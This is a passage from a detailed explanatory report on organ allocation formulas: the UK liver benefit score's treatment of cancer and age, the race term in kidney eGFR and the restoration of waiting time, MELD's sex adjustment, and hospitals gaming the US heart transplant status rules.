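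To find out why, the team calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then recalculated them after adding cancer to each case. Adding cancer made an offer less likely, because the models predicted that patients would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. A small tumour roughly doubled this predicted survival, and a large one increased it by about half.

NHSBT used separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of models could then have been reasonably accurate for its own group, but the score ranked both groups together, so the difference between the data sets looked like an effect of cancer.

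They compare this with a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for people with asthma. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients to intensive care, where they did well. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model, and the case is now a standard argument for interpretable models. The TBS is built from interpretable models, but reading their coefficients would not easily have revealed the TBS's fault. Someone had to run the same patient through both sets and compare the results.

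Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the scheme in a 2023 letter in the *Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader who cited it in a comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. This could be a good reason to make some cancer patients wait. But the risk of recurrence belongs in the utility model, and it can't explain why a tumour should lengthen life without a transplant.

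### Did the scheme save lives?

The best argument for the score is that fewer people died waiting for a liver. Using the national transplant registry, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found lower mortality on the waiting list and better survival from the time of listing under the scheme (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). Even Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the system it replaced.

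The later monitoring figures are less clear, because some years were much better than before the scheme but at least one was slightly worse. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Among adults who joined in each year since, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 percent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 percent since.

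A bad year does not prove that the score failed. Covid disrupted transplants, and the British Liver Trust (2023) said the number of adults waiting had risen by 50 percent since 2019/20. With more patients competing for each liver, deaths would rise under any rule. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly, which is a respectable result for a scheme that moved livers towards older patients.

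It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the score. Under the old regional system, each centre chose a patient by need. The new scheme introduced national sharing and the TBS on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need produced most of the improvement. Comparing the years before and after can't separate these effects. Simulations can test one rule at a time, but they rely on the same kind of survival predictions that are in dispute.

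### Was the choice of target the error?

Narayanan and colleagues think the main mistake was in what the models predict. They distinguish a model's target, the quantity it is built to predict, from the construct, the quantity its users want to know. The users wanted to know how many years of life a patient would gain, but the models predicted only the gain within five years. The researchers argue that public explanations of algorithms concentrate on inputs, such as whether age is included, although the target often matters more for fairness. NHSBT's list of factors shows that age counts, but readers also need to know about the five-year limit to see why the score doesn't count the years a young patient could gain after that.

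Narayanan and colleagues also say that predictive scores favour a utilitarian view, in which the best rule produces the most good overall, because other moral considerations are hard to calculate. Trivedi said patients found the effect on the young especially unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older patients more often developed it through habits such as drinking. The score ignores this difference. No committee would want to decide how many days to deduct for drinking, and Narayanan and colleagues think a formula that looks purely scientific lets officials avoid such arguments. The researchers would accept a utilitarian rule if the public had chosen it democratically.

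The reader who cited Prasad's letter objected to much of this, arguing that some rule is unavoidable when there are too few livers, and that the old system also relied on a statistical score. The reader added that critics of the TBS would replace it with another score, such as MELD, which has its own problems with cancer patients. The reader also thought it misleading to call an ordinary survival regression "AI".

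These are good replies to anyone who thinks doctors should go back to choosing patients without a formula, but Narayanan and colleagues don't argue for that. They say that predicting benefit is plausible in medicine and that the developers took a lot of care. The reader's objections also don't answer the complaint about the target, which would apply equally to a formula with three variables and one with 28. A stronger reply is that a limited horizon protects older patients, but NHSBT would then have to defend the limit as a choice about fairness and stop describing the aim as life-years.

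Prasad and colleagues also point out that any adjustment helps one patient by harming another. This is true while livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the 2018 change, which helped older patients by harming younger ones.

### How long correction took

NHSBT has corrected some faults much faster than others.

| Fault | First sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| An untested software change altered which patients appeared on match runs | 11 September 2019 | 19 September 2019 |
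| Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score | First three years after the launch in March 2018 | New model estimates on 4 October 2022 |
| The five-year limit undervalues young patients' gains | Patient group's warning in 2015 | Review complete by the end of 2025, change still to come |

An update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced the software error. The error was unrelated to the published rule, so nobody could have found it by reading the liver policy.

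Publishing the score does not seem to have prompted the cancer correction either. NHSBT changed the estimates five months before the *Lancet* letter appeared, and the charities attribute the change to NHSBT's own monitoring of who was getting livers. In April 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change had worked. NHSBT made another correction in May 2023, setting the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

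Openness helped more in the dispute over age, because researchers outside NHSBT could reproduce the score, measure how it affected younger patients and give Meredith a calculator. But NHSBT still leaves important information out of what it publishes. PSC Support and the other charities complained that the weight of each factor was unclear and asked for independent experts to review the calculation. The policy in force from October 2025 lists 16 patient factors and six donor factors, and still includes age. It also lists inpatient status, without a note that this has no effect for most patients.

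By then NHSBT had commissioned a full review of the scheme. PSC Support's September statement, which responds to a draft, describes proposals that would replace much of the 2018 design:

- a simpler score based on need, which would take account of quality of life as well as the risk of death;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- extra points for certain diagnoses, and a way for patients to appeal against their priority;
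- a public tool for calculating scores.

PSC Support backed these proposals but called it "deeply concerning" that NHSBT had left some previously agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. It wanted the new system to run on computers that staff could update quickly. The draft acknowledged that few validated measures of quality of life exist for liver patients, so the quality-of-life part may take longer.

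A score based on need would not predict survival after a transplant, so the five-year limit on that prediction would disappear. This would not necessarily help younger patients. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, an accurate prediction of death would still put them first. Leaving age out would move younger patients up, but more older patients would die. Narayanan and colleagues dislike removing age because, they argue, deleting a sensitive input is often ineffective or even counterproductive. They would rather collect better data, or set a fair distribution of livers across age groups and have the algorithm maximise benefit within it. The second option would require NHSBT to state openly how many livers each age group should get.

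In November 2025, NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported to its Liver Advisory Group that work was under way on the likely effects of the recommendations. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, NHSBT's head of transplant statistics, would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the Ian Rowe who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on the cancer fault.

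## Race and sex in the formulas

The draft UK review proposed to stop counting age directly in the liver score. The United States has had a similar argument about race and sex. Since 2022 the OPTN has removed race from two calculations used in the kidney rule, but in 2023 it added sex to the liver rule.

The lung weights and the UK's five-year limit are choices about how to use medical facts, but the facts themselves can also depend on a choice. Hospitals usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by putting blood test results into an equation, because measuring it directly is expensive and many laboratories don't offer the test. Any such estimate will be wrong for some patients. An estimate that is too high makes a sick patient look healthier than they are and delays their treatment, while one that is too low may let a patient start waiting for a transplant before others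 who are just as sick. Whoever picks the equation has therefore decided which patients face which error before anyone applies an allocation rule.

### How a kidney test delayed Black patients

Estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate of how many millilitres the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A patient who isn't on dialysis can start accruing waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20. The estimate relies on creatinine, which muscles produce and kidneys clear, so two people with equally good kidneys can get different results if one has more muscle.

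In 1999, researchers modified the standard equation to give Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine. The increase was 16 to 21 percent, depending on the version of the equation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the researchers relied on studies with few Black participants and on an old, false theory about creatinine levels. Lawsuits describe the theory as an assumption that Black people have more muscle.

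Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025), a summary of a court ruling, gives the multiplier for Black patients' eGFR as about 1.21. It would raise an eGFR of 18 to about 22.

| | Without the race term | With the race term |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR | 18.0 | 18.0 × 1.21 = 21.8 |
| Can start accruing waiting time | Yes | No |

With the race term, the patient would have to wait until the unadjusted result fell to 16.5, since 16.5 × 1.21 is about 20. The length of the delay depends on how fast the kidneys are failing.

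| Yearly fall in unadjusted eGFR | Time to fall from 20 to 16.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years |

Patients whose kidneys failed slowly therefore lost the most time. Starting dialysis ended the delay, because waiting time counts from that point in any case, but by then the patient had also lost the chance to avoid dialysis through a transplant.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and confirmed that they reached the threshold for joining the transplant waiting list sooner when the race term was left out. The commonly used estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly. An adjustment of a fifth to an already unreliable estimate was therefore determining who could start waiting.

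The kidney rule did not mention race, and OPTN policy did not allow race to influence allocation. A patient could have read the whole rule without learning that the race on their medical record affected their place in line.

### The end of the race term

For two decades most kidney doctors accepted the adjustment. ABC News's *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands of Black patients up transplant waitlist* quotes Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the OPTN's kidney committee, as saying it was "very widely accepted" and "what we were taught". According to Midpage's *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024), Randall, a Black patient who later sued, says the evidence that the adjustment lacked a scientific basis dates to 2011.

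The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 to reconsider the race term. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) quotes the kidney specialist Vanessa Grubbs, who remembers "a really heated battle". Some opponents argued that a new equation would not resolve the disparities in kidney disease. In 2021 the two organisations recommended an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

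The OPTN banned race-based calculations from 27 July 2022, but the ban did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. Hospitals could correct these patients' waiting-time start dates, but no further back than the day each patient had joined the list, and they did not have to. The OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that its board voted unanimously for a stronger remedy on 5 December 2022. From January 2023, every kidney program had a year to search its records for Black patients whose eGFR had been above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race term. The program then had to request credit for the lost time.

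Jazmin Evans had been accruing waiting time since April 2019. Good Morning America's *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands* quotes a video in which she showed a letter moving her start date to 2015. She had received a kidney by March 2024. Dexter Welch, who had joined the list in 2018, gained 2,417 days of waiting time after his hospital found a test from 2011.

Welch's credit covered years before he joined the list. A white patient with the same test result in 2011 who registered in 2018 would get no credit for those years, except for any time on dialysis. The OPTN could reply that the inflated results were one reason Black patients were not referred earlier. That must be true of many of them, but the remedy credits all of them as if they would have registered as soon as they qualified. Some would not have, and they gained more waiting time than they had lost because of the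 race term.

### What the restoration achieved

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 kidney transplant candidates, 31 percent of them Black, for a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), 21,119 people had received waiting-time credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of 51,061 years. Of these patients, 7,484 received a kidney during the study.

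When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, so Black candidates' gain relative to other candidates seems to have lasted.

An editorial published with the study said the findings debunked "faulty zero-sum concerns". This overstates the findings, because while kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up must move another down. If every additional transplant had been taken from other patients, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, because there are more than twice as many of them. A growing supply of kidneys could easily have hidden a change of that size, and Khazanchi himself cautioned that it may explain the result.

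Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some of the rest had never qualified for it, and others could not prove that they had. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 patients were eligible for consideration and 109 received credit, ranging from one month to 21 years. The hospital could not find the necessary laboratory records for 104 patients, and nine had already died.

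Jesse Schold points out in Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, that patients need an old blood test to get credit, and that people who saw doctors regularly are more likely to have one. Schold found large differences between hospitals in how many patients received credit. Khazanchi worries that the policy may even widen the gap between patients with steady care and those who learn about their disease only when their kidneys fail.

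The OPTN tightened the requirements in September 2025. Its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires hospitals to write down which records they will search and tell every kidney candidate whether they are eligible. Hospitals had until September 2026 to notify people who had registered since January 2024. They must also have a procedure for confirming each candidate's race. In a briefing with the same title, Poff (2025) calls race "the first criterion" for credit and notes concerns that hospitals might leave out patients of mixed ancestry.

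### Lawsuits over the race term

By October 2024, Black patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS, according to a Reuters count cited by Charlotte Robinson (2024) in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*. Several rely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance.

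Courts have reached different results on Title VI claims against UNOS. In February 2025 a federal judge in Tennessee rejected Welch's claim because the government pays UNOS for services under a contract, which the judge did not consider "assistance". Welch's state-law discrimination claim against UNOS and his discrimination claims against his hospital survived. A year later a federal judge in Georgia let a Title VI case by Cleveland Holt, a Black veteran, go ahead, as Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports. Holt says he should have been on the list in 2016 instead of 2019. In Randall's case against UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that the judge was considering whether Randall could represent thousands of other patients.

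UNOS has argued that the adjustment was long-standing medical practice and that UNOS did not develop it. In September 2026, it asked a court to dismiss a proposed class action, saying that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated eGFR (Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). This may help UNOS in court, but it is a weak moral defence. The OPTN chose the eGFR threshold of 20, and its ban in 2022 showed that it could also specify how to calculate eGFR.

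UNOS and the hospitals also argued that Welch and Randall had sued too late. The judges disagreed because both men had learned about the race term only in 2023, although researchers had published it more than 20 years earlier. Like Sarah Meredith in the UK, the two men could not have contested a calculation they had never heard of.

### Political challenges

Nobody appears to have sued over the restoration itself, but America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, has challenged the government's wider efforts on racial equity in transplantation. It sued for federal records in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* (2025), and objected to a Medicare payment program that rewards hospitals for performing more kidney transplants. The group said the program's rule violated Title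 VI and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Starting in July 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) removed health equity plans from its Increasing Organ Transplant Access program, which pays hospitals and does not rank patients. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026) describes the plans as voluntary, though America First Legal said they were voluntary only in name. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) nevertheless reported the change as the end of a requirement to consider race when allocating organs.

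The new CMS rule also states that allocation should rest on "objective and measurable medical criteria" and not on race. Because only patients registered as Black are eligible for the restoration, officials who applied this principle strictly might end it, leaving in place the delays caused by an earlier use of race. The restoration was still in force in June 2026. Outside transplantation, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools, though Oza reports that dozens of tools still include race.

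### The donor's race

Until October 2024, the KDPI, which ranks donated kidneys by their estimated risk of failure, counted a kidney as riskier if the donor was Black. This could make a usable kidney look like a bad one, though it did not lower any patient's place on the waiting list. Cynthia Delgado, a member of the OPTN's task force, expected that without this factor, some kidneys that surgeons might have thought unsuitable would get better scores (National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone*).

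Because the KDPI is a ranking, kidneys from Black donors can move up only if others move down. If kidneys from Black donors do fail sooner on average, the new score will also overestimate how long they last as a group. But the old score gave every Black donor the same penalty, including donors whose kidneys would have lasted for decades. The case for keeping the race term was also weak because the KDPI was never very accurate.

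### Why MELD gives women extra points

Women have less muscle than men on average, so they produce less creatinine. A woman can therefore have the same kidney damage as a man but a lower creatinine level, which gives her fewer MELD points. For example, if both have normal albumin, a man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL gets 4.5 points for it, while a woman with 1.3 mg/dL gets 2.9. The 1.33 points that MELD 3.0 adds for women would close most of this gap. A 13 percent rise in creatinine would add about the same number of points.

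Women on the liver transplant waiting list had 30 percent higher odds of dying than men and a 10 percent higher risk of removal because they had become too sick, according to studies cited in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*. Their transplant rate was 9 percent lower than men's before MELD and 14 percent lower under it. MELD's use of creatinine can't be the only cause of this gap, since the gap predates the score, but it probably widened it. In tests on past patients, MELD 3.0 correctly reclassified 15 percent of women and 4 percent of men.

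The correction is crude in places. Women with a lot of muscle get the extra points, and so do women on regular dialysis, whose muscle mass can't lower their scores because the formula ignores their creatinine tests. The OPTN also had to decide whom to count as a woman, and it introduced a separate field, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". In *Reply*, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) discuss this field in connection with transgender patients.

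The early results are disappointing. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) found that MELD 3.0 had not improved survival for women on the waiting list, although simulations had predicted fewer deaths. The extra points may be too few to matter much. They raise a woman's rounded score by only one or two, so she overtakes only men who were barely ahead of her.

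### Correcting a measure or scoring a group

People who defend terms for race or sex say the terms correct a measure that is inaccurate for one group. Opponents say a formula should not score people by the group they belong to. The race term in eGFR and the sex term in MELD are a good test of these arguments because both adjust for creatinine, and supporters justified both by citing differences in muscle.

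Someone who supports the sex term as a correction therefore needs another reason to reject the race term. The best reason is that the average difference in muscle between men and women is well established, whereas the race adjustment rested on small studies and a false theory. The terms also have different consequences. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, and the race term made them wait longer for treatment. The sex term gives priority to patients who were dying more often. This second reason is about fairness, so it cannot be derived by improving the equation's statistical fit.

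The objection to scoring patients by group works well against the race term but poorly against the sex term. Removing sex from MELD would not make the score neutral, because creatinine would still make women look healthier than they are. The objection would also rule out the 2021 kidney equation, which dropped race but kept sex. Supporters of the objection could accept a sex term where the biological difference is large and well measured, but they would then no longer be objecting to all group terms.

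The restoration is harder for them to reject than it looks, because it is closer to correcting an error in someone's record than to giving points to a group. It uses race to decide who is eligible, but only Black patients had their results multiplied, and each patient must provide a test showing that the multiplier mattered.

Where doctors can measure the underlying cause, they may not need a group term. *Sex-based Disparities in Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* notes that part of women's disadvantage in liver transplantation is related to height. Points for short stature would help short men as well. For kidneys, the Mayo Clinic and some other hospitals measured filtration directly instead of relying on eGFR, so their patients' waiting time did not depend on a race term.

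## Gaming of published criteria

A hospital can often change the facts that go into the formula that ranks its patients, even though it can't change the formula itself. Two dialysis sessions in a week would raise the score of the man in the MELD example from 24 to 31. His doctors decide whether he has those sessions, and because the rule is public, they know how many points the sessions would add.

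### Gaming, fraud and advocacy

Gaming means changing a patient's treatment or record to gain priority rather than because the patient's condition requires it. *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018), by the OPTN's ethics committee, focuses on treatments that doctors start, continue or increase for the "sole purpose" of moving a patient up the list. It treats bribery and false reports separately, as clear violations of law and policy.

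The table compares four things a doctor might do for a patient with a failing heart.

| What the doctor does | Is the record true? | Would the doctor do it if it earned no priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a heart pump because drugs have failed (sound treatment) | Yes | Yes |
| Asks a review board for more priority and describes the patient accurately (advocacy) | Yes | No, but the patient's treatment stays the same |
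| Inserts a pump although drugs would do as well (gaming) | Yes | No |
| Reports a pump or test result that doesn't exist (fraud) | No | No |

Fraud is the easiest of these to prove, because an auditor can compare the report with the patient's chart. When a doctor games the rule, the chart is accurate because the patient does have the pump. Only the doctor knows why they used it, and doctors often have several reasons, so a test of "sole purpose" would clear almost everyone.

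A hospital can also game a record without entering anything false. During a short illness, the eGFR of someone with mild kidney disease may drop from its usual 50 to below 20, the threshold for waiting time, and then recover fully. If the hospital registers that patient during the illness, waiting time starts to accrue, perhaps decades before the patient needs a kidney.

### A heart rule built on treatments

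The US heart allocation rule sorts patients into classes called statuses. There were originally three, and the top one had become crowded with patients whose illness varied in severity. The OPTN replaced them with six in October 2018. June 2018 slides on MyLVAD and Messick's *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2025) show that a patient's status still depends largely on treatment.

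| Status | Examples of treatments that can qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs |
| 2 | A balloon pump in the aorta, or another temporary pump inserted through a blood vessel |
| 3 | Inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat) at a high dose or in combination, with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Inotropes without such monitoring, or a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a long-term pump that patients can live with at home |

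For some treatments the hospital must also report measurements showing cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the other organs working. The OPTN used treatments as criteria because it thought the available data were too poor for a score like MELD, according to *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019).

Treatment is a reasonable guide to illness as long as doctors choose it for medical reasons, but the rule gives them another reason to choose it. Khazanie and Drazner describe a patient with low blood pressure, low output from the heart and pressure backing up into the lungs. Some doctors would insert a balloon pump, which gives the patient status 2, while others would start inotropes, which give status 3. Both treatments are acceptable, but they give the patient very different chances of getting a heart. In *Changes to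 Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification*, Bradbrook, Lindblad and colleagues found 1,891 transplants per 100 patient-years at status 2 and 305 at status 3. At constant rates, the average wait would be about 19 days at status 2 and 120 days at status 3.

The difference can justify the pump even when it has no medical advantage over drugs. Messick reports about 7 deaths per 100 patient-years among patients who qualified for status 3 through inotropes. At that rate, a patient has a 2.3 percent risk of dying in 120 days and a 0.4 percent risk in 19. A pump that added less than about two percentage points of risk would therefore be good for this patient. (The estimate is rough, because the death rate comes from only four deaths.)

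When doctors step up treatment to move a patient up the heart transplant list, other patients wait longer. In an essay published by KPBS (2016), the doctor Matthew Movsesian explained why the practice is still hard to refuse. If he believes that other doctors are doing it, he puts his own patient at a disadvantage by not doing the same. Once every hospital does it, the patients are back in roughly their old order, but all of them face the extra medical risk of more intensive treatment.

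### What hospitals did after October 2018

Because the criteria were public, researchers could use the treatments of patients from before the change to estimate which status each would have had under the new rule. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports an expected 7.0 percent of patients at status 1 or 2. Between December 2018 and February 2020, hospitals listed 25.5 percent at those statuses, roughly 830 more people than expected.

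The increase was widespread. After adjusting for differences between patients, Ran and colleagues found that 91 of 96 hospitals listed more patients at the top two statuses than expected. The excess ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. The odds of using the new top statuses were nearly ten times as high at hospitals in areas that had the highest transplant rates for the old top status.

Before the heart allocation policy changed, 13 percent of patients had a balloon pump at the time of transplant. Afterwards nearly 40 percent did, according to Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*. Huckaby and colleagues found a rise from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of the "device game". The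 University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* reports that the use of some pumps rose up to fivefold, and more among men than among women.

Use of exceptions rose even more than use of balloon pumps. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared first listings in the winter and spring after the change with those in the same months a year earlier. The share with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points and the share with an exception by 12, while the share on low-dose inotropes fell by 18.

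The OPTN created the extra statuses partly so that fewer patients would need exceptions. *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of heart transplants going to patients with exceptions instead rose from 10.0 percent in the three years before the change to 32.3 percent in the three years after it. Review boards approved 95.7 percent of initial requests. Patients hold the requested status while the board considers their case, so 42 of the 184 patients whose requests the boards declined received a heart at that status anyway.

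### How much of this was gaming?

The best evidence that the rule changed treatment comes from comparing transplant hospitals with hospitals that had nothing to gain from it. Varshney and colleagues, whose study Messick describes, looked at patients admitted with cardiogenic shock from worsening heart failure. In the year after the rule change, the use of temporary pumps for these patients rose at transplant hospitals but not in other cardiac intensive care units. A general improvement in medicine should have increased pump use in both.

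Balloon pumps and similar devices don't generally help patients with stiff or thickened heart muscle, or with heart defects from birth. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* found that most of these patients were at status 4 when they joined the list and tended to be at status 2 by the time of transplant. They seem to have moved up through balloon pumps, although the OPTN had created exceptions specifically for their diseases. This could be seen as gaming, or as doctors finding a way to get higher priority for patients when the rule didn't adequately measure how ill they were.

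The same doubt applies more widely. A balloon pump is a poor way to support a patient for months but may be a good one for a week. In one study that Carmack cites, status 2 patients waited a median of six days under the new rule. Some doctors may therefore have chosen the pump because they expected a heart soon, which is a medical reason, though it exists only because of the rule.

Khazanie and Drazner think people should stop using the word "gaming" for these decisions. They argue that it suggests something nefarious, when the doctor is at the bedside of a dying patient and has a primary duty to that person. They don't think "advocacy" is accurate either, because hospitals gain money and reputation from doing more transplants, and a small program can lose insurance contracts after a few unexpected deaths. Drazner sat on the OPTN committee responsible for the heart rule from 2014 to 2017.

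"Gaming" is a bad description of most doctors' motives, but an allocation rule has to work whatever those motives are. A patient who loses a heart to someone less ill is no better off because the other patient's doctor meant well. The ethics committee accepted that stepping up treatment may sometimes be best for the individual patient, but rejected the practice because patients on the waiting list as a whole gain nothing from it.

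The exceptions are also less suspicious than they seem from their number alone. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that, at statuses 1 and 2, patients with exceptions died less often than patients who met the standard criteria. They still died much more often than patients at lower statuses, so no other status would have suited them better. This supports many of the boards' approvals, though it can't show that each patient needed the exception.

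### Fewer deaths, but not for everyone

Even so, the 2018 rule did much of what the OPTN wanted. Golbus and colleagues counted 843 patients who died or became too ill for a transplant in the period before the change and 578 in an equally long period after it. Hospitals listed almost the same number of people in both periods. But they performed 853 more transplants in the second, and a larger supply of hearts would have saved lives under either rule.

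In *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*, Quader, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. The drop in total deaths is better evidence, because adding healthier patients to a status lowers its death rate without saving anyone. Bradbrook and colleagues also found that the new statuses separated patients by risk of death better than the old ones, and that survival six months after transplant did not change significantly.

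Patients with an LVAD did worse, and Messick cites a study in which the share who went on to a transplant after receiving the device fell from 35 to 18.6 percent. Doctors began to call the LVAD a "bridge to nowhere", because a patient who stayed well on it had little chance of getting a heart. In response, the OPTN's heart committee proposed giving LVAD patients status 3 after six years on the device and status 2 after eight, with both periods a year shorter in a second phase. Time on a device is hard to game, because few doctors would implant a pump to gain priority six years later.

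### Closing the balloon pump route

Commenters on the OPTN's 2016 draft had warned that balloon pumps are easy to insert and that hospitals would use them to reach status 2. The committee added stricter conditions and checked the death rates. Patients with balloon pumps then died about as often as others in the proposed status 2, so the committee left the pumps there. By October 2022, the death rate of patients with balloon pumps was closer to that of status 3.

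This pattern fits Goodhart's law, which Anagnostides and colleagues cite: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The committee's data had been sound, but they described patients whose doctors had inserted the pump when it gave patients less priority for a transplant. The new rule changed which patients received one.

In December 2023 the OPTN's board approved a stricter test. The hospital must show that it tried inotropes in the seven days before inserting the pump and that the patient remained in shock, with a systolic blood pressure below 90 and two other measurements past set limits. Every 14 days, it must show that the patient still needs the pump. Emergencies and patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm are exempt. The committee also applied the test to other pumps inserted through a blood vessel, so that hospitals would not simply switch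 devices.

Carmack estimates that between 65 and 83 percent of the 2,206 balloon pump listings in the rule's first three years would have failed the new test. Doctors did not necessarily game all of those cases. Nobody had required them to try inotropes first, so many had no reason to do it or to report it. Some commenters also objected that low death rates among patients with balloon pumps might mean that the pumps work. The objection is fair, because a treatment that keeps patients alive makes them look less urgent than they would be without it, but the committee did not change the proposal in response.

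Under the new test, treatment with inotropes also helps a patient qualify for status 2. Several commenters asked how long the course must last, and the committee left that to doctors' judgement. A hospital that wants status 2 for a patient could therefore try the drugs briefly and move on to the pump. The required measurements make this harder but not impossible.

No results were available for a long time because the OPTN couldn't implement the change until the federal Office of Management and Budget approved the new data forms. At the end of April 2025, nearly 17 months after the board's vote, the OPTN was still waiting. In May 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledged that hospitals have to use measurements to justify devices, but thought this still left "too much room to play the device game".

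### False records in Chicago, Germany and Houston

In the 1990s, liver patients in intensive care had priority over those who were not. Federal and state authorities alleged that three Chicago hospitals had falsely reported patients as critically ill and kept them in intensive care to move them to the top of the list. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid financial penalties, according to the OPTN's ethics paper. If the allegations were true, the hospitals combined gaming with fraud, since they did keep the patients in intensive care but misreported how ill they were.

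Germany uses MELD to allocate livers, and in 2012 a scandal broke there over doctors who had made their patients look sicker than they were. In the best-known case, at Göttingen, the false reports included dialysis that had not taken place. Reporting dialysis exploited the same feature of MELD that gives the man in the example seven extra points. The OPTN says that organ donation in Germany fell by 20 to 40 percent afterwards.

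The ethics paper also says the scandal led to "multiple convictions", but it relies on an article from 2013, before the main trial had ended. A Göttingen court acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the case of attempted manslaughter in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Prosecutors could not prove that he intended the death of any patient he pushed down the list. Falsifying data to gain priority became a specific crime in Germany only in 2013, too late to apply to his case. The ethics paper calls the person who loses out a "statistical victim", and the trial showed how hard it is to prove homicide with such a victim.

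In the Houston case, by contrast, the donor criteria entered for liver patients kept them from receiving offers. In April 2024 Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center halted its liver and kidney transplants after it said a doctor had made inappropriate changes to those criteria. Families later sued. A patient could have correctly calculated a high MELD score and still have had no chance of a liver, because the MELD formula does not include the donor criteria.

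### From intensive care to blood tests

The history of the liver rule suggests that the amount of gaming depends a good deal on which criteria are used. Before 2002, many hospitals routinely admitted waiting patients to intensive care only to improve their position, according to a study that the ethics paper cites. The economist Jason Snyder found that hospitals used intensive care more in areas where more transplant centres competed for livers, although their patients were not sicker. When the switch to MELD removed intensive care from the rule in 2002, intensive care use fell most sharply in the areas with several centres, which illness alone can't easily explain. Researchers had found a similar pattern for hearts in the 1990s, when hospitals in competitive areas were the most likely to list patients at the top status.

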